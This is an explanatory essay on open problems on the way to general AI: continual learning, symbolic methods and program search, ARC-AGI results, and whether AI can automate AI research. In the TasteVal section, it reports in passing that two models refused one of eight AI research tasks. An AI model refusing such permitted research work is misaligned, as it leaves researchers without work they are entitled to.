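The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. But *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) explains that simply updating the parameters with new data often causes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones.

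Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, u and v. Task A requires u + v = 2, and training on it leaves both parameters at 1. Task B requires u = 3. Its loss doesn't depend on v, so training on B alone raises u to 3 and leaves v at 1. The sum is now 4, and the network fails at A. Training on a mixture of A and B would instead lead to u = 3 and v = −1, which satisfies both tasks. Developers can therefore limit forgetting by mixing old data with new, but for a large model that means another expensive training run.

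Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He points to the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. The algorithm mainly addresses a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, so it has not yet been shown to cure forgetting in large language models.

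### Training while reading

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, had a model train on a text as it read it:

1. The model processes a block of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. The software calculates the average loss on the block and takes one training step, Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − ηgᵢ. W stands for the parameters, g for the gradient of the loss and η for the size of the step.
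3. The model continues to the next block with the new parameters. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it can remember anything earlier only through the changes to its parameters.

Tandon and colleagues updated only certain layers in the last quarter of the network and put a fixed layer beside each of them to protect what the model already knew. They also changed the original training by running the whole procedure on many training texts to find starting parameters that would predict well after the updates, rather than parameters that predict well without them, as in ordinary pretraining.

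With three billion parameters and a text of 128,000 tokens, the model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention and predicted the text slightly better. But it did very badly when it had to find a passkey hidden in a long text:

| Length of text (tokens) | Full attention | Training while reading | Share of text within the attention window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 100% | 46% | 50% |
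| 32,000 | 100% | 24% | 25% |
| 64,000 | 100% | 13% | 12.5% |
| 128,000 | 99% | 6% | 6.3% |

The last two columns are almost the same, so the model probably found the passkey only when it was within the last 8,000 tokens. A version with the same short window and no updates scored 7% on the longest text. The updates seem to have captured the subject and style of a text, which help with prediction, but not an arbitrary number, and a scientist's assistant would need to remember both.

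The changes also last for only one document. The model starts the next from the same original parameters, so it learns continually within a document but not from one month to the next.

### Memory at several speeds

Behrouz and colleagues see a transformer as a system with only two speeds. Attention adapts to every token, while the layers that store knowledge do not change after training. They propose adding layers that update at speeds in between. The faster ones adapt quickly but soon lose information, while the slower ones keep it longer and may be able to restore part of what the faster ones lose.

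In one test, a design of this kind, called Hope, learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other and then translated from both. An ordinary model could learn either language from its context, but its performance collapsed when it had to learn both in sequence. With three extra levels of memory, Hope did almost as well on the sequence as the ordinary model did on each language separately.

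This is an advance on forgetting, though the sequence had only two languages and the largest model the team adapted had eight billion parameters. Exact recall was a problem here too. In a test with several similar items hidden in 16,000 tokens, a small version of Hope without ordinary attention found the right one 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a transformer and 60.8% for a version of Hope that kept ordinary attention. Changing parameters therefore looks more useful as an addition to attention than as a replacement for it.

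People also consolidate memories during sleep, when the brain replays recent experience. Behrouz and colleagues think this stage may be even more important than immediate consolidation, but they did not try to reproduce it.

### Sutskever's case for an age of research

In November 2025, Sutskever said that language models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first.

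The difference in data is certainly enormous. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 110 million by the age of 15, while a typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or roughly 180,000 times as many. Driving is a similar case. A writer for Transformer qualified for a Florida licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. (Waymo runs a taxi service, so it did not need all those miles just to learn to drive.)

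Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving. But Sutskever pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and neither existed for most of our evolution. He concluded that people may simply have better learning algorithms. His observation is some evidence for this, but evolution could also have supplied general abilities that happen to help with mathematics.

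One difference Sutskever discussed is that a learner driver can tell how well a lesson is going without waiting for the test. In reinforcement learning, a value function provides a similar signal by estimating partway through a task how it will turn out. If a model works on a proof for a thousand steps and then finds that the approach is hopeless, a value function lets it learn from that at once, whereas a simple training program without one has to wait for a finished answer. Sutskever expects value functions to save computation, but he thinks a model could learn the same things more slowly without them. He said he had ideas about the deeper principle behind human learning but could not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

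He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said research is now the priority again because the data is finite. He did not think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also doubted that testing a new idea requires the largest computers, since the experiments behind the original transformer used no more than 64 GPUs each.

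Some of his evidence is out of date. He described a coding model that introduced a second bug while fixing the first, then brought back the first when he complained. Models have become much better at programming since then, but that does not show that they need fewer examples to learn it.

### Hassabis's list

Besides continual learning and long-term planning, Hassabis says AI still needs more efficient context windows. He said the brain attends only to what is important, while an AI system processes everything in its context the same way, which is inefficient. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* adds items from other interviews, including world models, consistent performance across tasks, and the ability to invent hypotheses instead of only proving existing ones. Hassabis noted that a system can play Go at world-champion level and asked whether one could invent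 the game.

The same post argues that this list does not fit his short timelines, because researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades. It suggests forecasting each problem separately, which would probably lead people to expect AGI later. That would make sense if each problem needed its own breakthrough. But reasoning was also on Hassabis's list in early 2025, and within two years AI systems were proving famous conjectures. Planning of long software tasks improved over the same period, largely through the same methods, but continual learning has not improved in the same way.

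### Whether long contexts could be enough

Defenders of scaling can reply that people do not learn quickly from scratch. A teenager who learns to drive in 50 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move, and was born with abilities shaped by evolution. Pretraining gives a model similar preparation, and the developer pays for it once and can copy the result. On this view, the fair comparison is how quickly a person and a pretrained model each learn something new.

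Models do well on that comparison. When OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they reported that larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. Astra used few moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which fits the same trend. If this trend continues and context windows keep growing, a model could learn a job by keeping its whole working history in its context window, without any change to its parameters.

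However, research can generate a very long history. Chandrasekaran and Astra used about 400 million tokens on their quantum gravity paper, forty times the capacity of a ten-million-token window. An agent would have to condense the record and look up details when needed. People do this too, so it doesn't rule out the approach, but the agent would again depend on its notes. More memory also would not fix every failure. In the LongChang experiments, Astra usually stopped exploring long before it ran out of turns.

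### AlphaZero as a model

David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on games, thinks the main problem is that language models learn from people at all. His model for an alternative is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying a single human game (Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da nova startup bilionária de IA* (2026)). It worked like this:

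1. A neural network takes a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these outputs to explore what might follow from the promising moves, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. The training software adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the result. The better network then makes the next search stronger.

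Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the loss for each position is

L = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move, π is the probability assigned by the search and p is the probability assigned by the network. Σ is a sum over the moves.

AlphaZero learned chess without human data by playing about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A person playing one-hour games without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero therefore learned much less efficiently than any grandmaster, but this hardly mattered because a computer can play a game of chess at almost no cost.

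It also had exact rules, a clear result after every game and an opponent of exactly its own strength. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* mentions that Silver's later systems mastered such games without knowing the rules in advance, so a system can do without exact rules, but those systems still needed a score. In physics, the rules are what researchers are trying to find, and they have no score that shows a new principle is right. Accurate prediction is not enough to show this, since GPT-5.5 predicted very well with wrong laws in DiscoverPhysics.

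### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledge that agents like AlphaZero never made the leap from closed games to open-ended problems. They want to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself with the breadth of language models. Like Altman in 2023, they doubt that imitating people can produce new scientific insights. Their agents would differ from most present systems in four ways:

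- **Streams.** An agent would act and learn for months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- **Actions and observations.** It would run code, read sensors or control a telescope, as well as exchange text with people.
- **Grounded rewards.** Its reward would come from measured consequences, not from an expert's opinion of a plan.
- **Planning from experience.** It would predict the effects of its actions with a world model and correct the model when it was wrong.

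The change in rewards matters most for discovery. If a physicist scores an agent's proposed experiments before anyone runs them, the agent learns to propose what physicists already like. Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned in Newtonian terms. They write that an agent can get beyond the ideas it was trained on only by interacting with the world, and that otherwise it becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

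They suggest that a user could set a goal and a neural network could translate it into measurable signals. For example, an agent looking for a stronger material could use tensile strength as its reward. This example is convincing because a laboratory can measure strength in minutes. Their example of an agent that tries to reduce global warming, with carbon dioxide levels as its reward, is much less convincing. Billions of people affect those levels, so the agent could hardly tell whether its own actions had helped.

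Silver and Sutton's proposal is closer to current methods than the talk of a new era suggests. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. All the leading developers now use this method, reinforcement learning with a verifier. Silver and Sutton also count adaptation within a context window as learning from experience, so a language-model agent with a good enough memory could qualify without any change to its parameters.

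### What the new companies have shown

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*). In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round. Kahn reported in September that the company had confirmed hiring four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II (*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026).

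Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is even more secretive. When Nvidia invested in July 2026, the two-year-old company had released no product and given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Nvidia saw some of SSI's research before investing, so its investment is better evidence for SSI's approach than Sutskever's reputation is, but Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will need. The deal should increase SSI's computing power tenfold within a year. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes Sutskever as saying only that the work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

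In late August, Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* that an investor expected SSI's first model within days, and that the model apparently updated its parameters while reading. The technical claims came from unnamed experts and a researcher's post that did not name the company, so they are little more than rumour.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's model of it will always need updating. They aim to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left OpenAI to work on continual learning at a company called Core Automation.

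These researchers have strong records, and the money lets them test their ideas. So far, though, the public evidence for continual learning comes mainly from small published experiments like Hope, not from these companies.

### Research that lasts for years

In 1915 Einstein returned to the expression that he and Grossmann had wrongly rejected in 1913. To do the same, a machine would need an exact record of the expression and its reasons for rejecting it, which notes could supply, as Einstein's notebook did. It would also need to understand the subject better than it had two years earlier, and it is less clear that notes could supply that understanding.

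When a problem requires no experiments, a model's speed may make up for its poor memory. OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem finished within days by sharing their findings as they went. Experimental programmes can't be shortened this way, and developers replace their models every few months, so a five-year programme might use ten or more models. Each new model could read its predecessor's notes and might have trained on the published results. But each handover would lose whatever nobody wrote down, such as a feel for which measurements to distrust.

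Even with a lasting memory, an agent would have to learn from few examples. To learn which research programmes are worth starting, it would need to see the outcomes of many of them. A thousand five-year programmes run at the same time would produce a thousand results in five years, whereas AlphaZero got that many from its chess games in less than a second.

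## Combining language models with symbolic methods and program search

One way to learn from few examples is to look for an explicit rule. Someone who sees 1 become 5, 2 become 8 and 3 become 11 may work out that y = 3x + 2. They can then apply the formula to a number as large as a million, because x is a variable and can take any value. Symbolic AI, which is built from such rules, led the field for decades until neural networks overtook it in the early 2010s.

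### Marcus's case for rules and variables

Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks need symbolic machinery. His *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes networks as good at learning but weak at generalising, and symbolic systems as the reverse. He wants hybrids with explicit variables and with structured representations that reliably distinguish "horse rides astronaut" from "astronaut rides horse". They should also keep individuals separate from kinds, as a database does. He warned in 2001 that a network without this separation would overgeneralise and make things up.

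His favourite evidence includes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of rings between pegs without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. One short procedure solves it for any number of rings. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that reasoning models that could solve small stacks failed with eight rings when they could not write code. But eight rings take at least 255 moves. A model that followed the procedure with 99.5% accuracy on each move would solve the puzzle only 28% of the time, so the failures don't prove that the models lacked the procedure.

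A robot experiment at Tufts University is harder to explain away, because even the larger of its two puzzles had only four blocks. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. On a four-block version that was new to all of them, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. But a puzzle with a few exact rules is nearly the best case for a symbolic planner, and Marcus acknowledges that this hybrid was built for the purpose.

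Symbolic rules can also greatly reduce the amount of training data a system needs. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about how they are arranged. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task. Mao's system needs 70,000 to reach the same accuracy, and it reaches 92% with 7,000.

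### Chollet's program search

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and he treats a new skill as a new program. He proposes that a system search for a short program that reproduces the few examples it has, using a neural network to guide the search.

Program search needs a neural network's guesses because there are too many programs to try them all. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ programs ten steps long, and a computer that tried a million a second would take about 3,100 years to test them. If a network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 59,049 programs would remain, and the same computer could try them in under a tenth of a second.

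### Finding Kepler's third law

Symbolic regression, the method behind the dark matter formula, is a search of this kind restricted to formulas. Suppose a researcher gives the software the average distance from the Sun (a) and the orbital period (T) of the six planets Kepler knew, both relative to the Earth's. The values of a and T are 0.387 and 0.241 for Mercury, 0.723 and 0.615 for Venus, 1 and 1 for the Earth, 1.524 and 1.881 for Mars, 5.203 and 11.86 for Jupiter, and 9.54 and 29.46 for Saturn.

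The software starts with random formulas, keeps the better ones and alters them by swapping, adding or removing symbols. In this example, a formula's score is its average percentage error plus one point for every variable, constant and operation, and the software chooses the formula with the lowest score.

| Formula for T | Average error | Symbols | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 36.8% | 1 | 37.8 |
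| a × a | 68.9% | 3 | 71.9 |
| 0.6 × a + 0.3 × a × a | 10.1% | 9 | 19.1 |
| a × √a | 0.04% | 4 | 4.0 |
| Polynomial with six constants | 0% | 21 | 21.0 |

The winner is T = a√a. Squaring both sides gives T² = a³, which is Kepler's third law.

The polynomial fits the six planets perfectly because six constants are enough to fit any six points. But for Uranus, at a distance of 19.19, it gives a period of about minus 590 years. Kepler's law gives 84.1 years, and the true figure is 84.0. The result therefore depends heavily on the penalty for complexity, which a person has to set. With a penalty of a thousandth of a point per symbol, the polynomial would have scored better than Kepler's law.

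The researcher also chose the variables. Io, a moon of Jupiter, orbits at a distance of 0.00282 astronomical units, so the formula gives it a period of 1.3 hours, but its true period is 42.5 hours. The formula lacks the mass of the central body, which was the same for all six planets because they all orbit the Sun. The search could not have added that mass to the formula, because it wasn't in the data. The formula also doesn't explain why the planets follow it. Newton explained this by deriving the law from his theory of gravity, and his version includes the central mass.

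A language model could suggest variables from what it has read, which is a good reason to combine language models with program search. The search itself doesn't need a language model. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that scores programs on error and simplicity, and has rediscovered known differential equations from sparse, noisy data.

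### AlphaEvolve

Random edits work for short formulas, but they nearly always break a long program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has a language model make the edits instead:

1. A person supplies a working program and a scorer, which runs any version of the program and returns a number.
2. The software selects some of the best programs so far and shows them to the language model.
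3. The model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scorer tests the new versions, the software saves the promising ones, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. The language model improved a program that searches for such methods, and that program found the 48 multiplications.

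Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but the method still works when each entry is itself a block of a larger matrix, so the saving compounds. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. (The actual time saved may be less, because computers also have to add numbers and move them around.)

### The ARC-AGI scores

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this ability to find a new rule from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects fall as if pulled by gravity. GPT-4o, a 2024 model without long reasoning, solved about 5%. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76%, or 88% with far more computation.

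ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6% and the best "refinement" system, which has a model revise its answers repeatedly, scored 54%. The average human test-taker scores 60%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%. The winning score in ARC Prize's annual contest, in which systems must run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt while working on a puzzle.

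ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games in March 2026 and penalises wasted moves heavily. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a level's score is calculated by dividing the number of human moves by the number of AI moves and squaring the result, so a model that takes 100 moves where a person took ten scores 1%. The table shows how quickly scores rose, both on the standard test and with settings that preserve a model's reasoning between moves.

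| 2026 | Model | Standard test | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The early scores support the sceptics. Models trained mainly to predict text did badly on ARC-AGI-1, as Chollet had expected, and large gains came only when models began to reason at length about each puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both older tests but 7.8% on the new one. Marcus would predict this drop, though the lost reasoning and the squared penalty account for part of it.

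The later scores support the defenders, because they showed within six months that the first scores were not evidence of a lasting barrier. In July, Alberto observed in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they did so when their reasoning was preserved.

Some of the improvement may come from training on similar games, since developers knew the format by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unusual way.

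The test results also give some support to the view that scale is not the only route. Case and Danger's system, which has no neural network, solved 13.3% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each, and 31.5% of the contest's puzzles when they combined it with the neural system that won in 2025. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with only 75 million parameters, designed around the grid format, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The same model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

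### Whether the hybrid already exists

Marcus thinks developers have quietly adopted his approach. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which contains a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, much of it IF-THEN rules. He also counts AlphaEvolve and the code interpreters that chatbots use as hybrids. Chollet agrees about code interpreters and says even AlphaGo was a hybrid by the accepted definition.

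A language model that writes a proof for Lean to check is clearly a hybrid on that definition, because it combines a statistical system with a strictly logical one. But the definition is too broad to explain much about why these systems work. Marcus writes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling, but a count of IF-THEN rules can't establish that, because nearly all large programs contain many of them. Testing his claim would require running the same model with and without the symbolic parts, then putting a weaker model into the same software.

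ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the second of these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with its reasoning preserved, and five weeks later Astra scored 99.9% with similar settings. OpenAI tested Sol and ARC Prize tested Astra, possibly on different games, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from the difference between the models. The settings helped both models a great deal, but they improve memory and contain no rules about the games. Chollet considers such settings fair for this reason, as long as they are available to everyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

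Astra's use of its memory is better evidence for Marcus's view than Claude Code is. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Marcus had complained that the Tufts hybrid could not work out for itself what structure a new task requires, and Astra did roughly that. He therefore seems to have been right that explicit rules help with unfamiliar problems, although a trained network produced these rules and nobody had to build them in.

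Marcus calls the present hybrids a starting point and still wants better knowledge, reasoning and world models. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argues that an AGI would not have needed Alpöge to guide it.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton drew the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computation repeatedly outperform those programs. He told Nature in 2025 that the lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

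Cyc is a good example of what he warns against. Since 1984, its engineers have been writing down common sense as logical statements, such as "a daughter is a child". It now has more than 25 million of them, yet systems that learned from text overtook it in general use. In a smaller example from ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 used software that people had written for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

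Symbolic methods don't have to be manually crafted. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" recommends two general methods, learning and search, and AlphaEvolve uses both. Its programs are symbolic, but people don't write the improvements, and more computation lets it try more of them. Sutton's essay is therefore a strong argument against Cyc, whose rules people wrote by hand, but a weak one against program search. Stockfish, the leading chess program, also combines a neural network with a search through legal moves.

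Sutton and Marcus could therefore both accept a system that learns its own rules. Mao hopes for one that invents symbols people don't have yet, and compares this to discovering a concept such as mass. In the Kepler example, that would mean noticing that Io doesn't fit the formula and introducing a new quantity to account for it. Astra's shorthand described games with fixed rules and fully visible boards, whereas data on a planet's orbit don't include the mass of the Sun.

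## Whether AI could find the missing method itself

World models, continual learning and program search are all candidates for what language models lack, and AI may help people find the answer. In March 2026 Altman suggested using AI to look for a better architecture than the transformer. If that worked, the dispute over scaling would matter much less, because language models that fell short of general intelligence could still help find the method that reaches it.

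The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers can find the missing method by experiment.
2. The experiments are cheap enough to run in large numbers.
3. Current AI systems can choose good experiments.

Whether AI agents could find the missing method through experiments depends on which ability is missing. If it is continual learning, a developer can teach a model a hundred new things, then test whether it knows them and has forgotten nothing else. Agents could try thousands of designs against such a test. If the missing ability is judgement about which questions matter, a quick test is much harder to write, because it may take years to find out whether a question was a good one.

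Many of the experiments are cheap. Forty hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, cost about $100. LeCun's small world model trains on one GPU in a few hours, so language-model agents could even test the designs of people who consider language models a dead end. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing it at large scale is expensive. At the same hourly price, one day on 100,000 GPUs would cost about $6 million, enough for 60,000 of the forty-hour runs.

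### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments. Its eight AI research tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and their details are secret so that nobody can train on them. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code for every model, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. Each run gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100.

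The team also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task was the standard for judging the models. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A model that takes 20 hours to match the score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

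| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refused one task, so their figures cover the other seven. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The best multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

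The quality of the final results has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because late improvements are hard to get. Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 1.00 after 40 hours, and a model reaches 1.00 after 20 hours but ends at only 1.05. Its multiplier is 2, but its final result is just 5% better. That speed saves a company a lot of computing time, but the best result the researcher can reach matters more to someone looking for a breakthrough.

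Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts introduced no new components either, which makes this weaker evidence against the models. Of the experts' submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed the structure of at least one component. An important method could also consist mostly of existing components. The transformer, for example, relied on attention, which other researchers had already used, and dropped the step-by-step processing of earlier networks.

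The models had a clear score to aim for, which a search for AGI lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the drop suggests that results from tasks with a clear score overstate how well models would do at open-ended research.

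### Choosing the problem

*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. TasteVal gives the model the problem, so it doesn't test strategic taste.

The evidence on strategic taste is thinner and less favourable. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research "intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But OpenAI's staff rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In OpenAI's November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete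 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments.

METR's November update shows a similar pattern. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, but they did badly at designing AI evaluations.

Strategic taste is hard to measure. Anthropic has built a benchmark that compares models' assessments of research proposals with those of experienced AI safety researchers, using cases where the researchers agree. A model would therefore lose marks for rating highly an idea that the researchers had wrongly dismissed.

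If language models lack the judgement to pick the right problem, they would struggle to find the missing method themselves, because finding it requires that judgement. People can pick the problems and leave the experiments to agents, which is roughly how OpenAI works now. That would speed up the search, but its direction would still depend on people.

### The bottleneck calculation

How much faster it would go depends on the work that AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole runs faster by a factor of

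1/((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the speed-up is 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed five.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but in practice they do more of the tasks that have become quicker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. According to METR (2026), an eightfold increase could mean that coding is at least 23 times faster but other work now limits progress, so extra code adds little. It could also mean that coding has sped up much less and extra code is still valuable. The amount of code is consistent with both, and neither implies that research as a whole is going eight times faster.

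### What the laboratories have measured

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found that capabilities were growing at about 1.9 times the earlier rate and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On those figures, AI has added about 70% to the old pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast. By the bottleneck formula, for example, a twelvefold speed-up on 45% of the work makes the whole only 1.7 times faster.

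METR's estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. But automating more of the research could make progress even faster.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's own capability index had risen steadily. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

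By contrast, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AI's help in building its successors was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But he did not explain how Google uses AI for this work. He also attributed much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no big sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

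The October report is better evidence than the interview because it contains measurements. Both could still be right, because AI could be contributing a great deal while the overall rate of progress stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed as easy improvements ran out. Neither company's figures yet show the 3.6-fold speed-up in the worked example.

### Computing power

The most likely limit on further acceleration is the computing power available for experiments. A company can start another thousand agents in minutes, but it cannot get another thousand GPUs that quickly, and the agents also need GPUs to run.

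Hassabis said in January that shortages, especially of memory chips, were already limiting how fast AI could scale (Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Companies must also divide their chips between research and a growing number of users. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. It asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. It separately asked how much of their team's staff they would give up, and the median answer was 40%.

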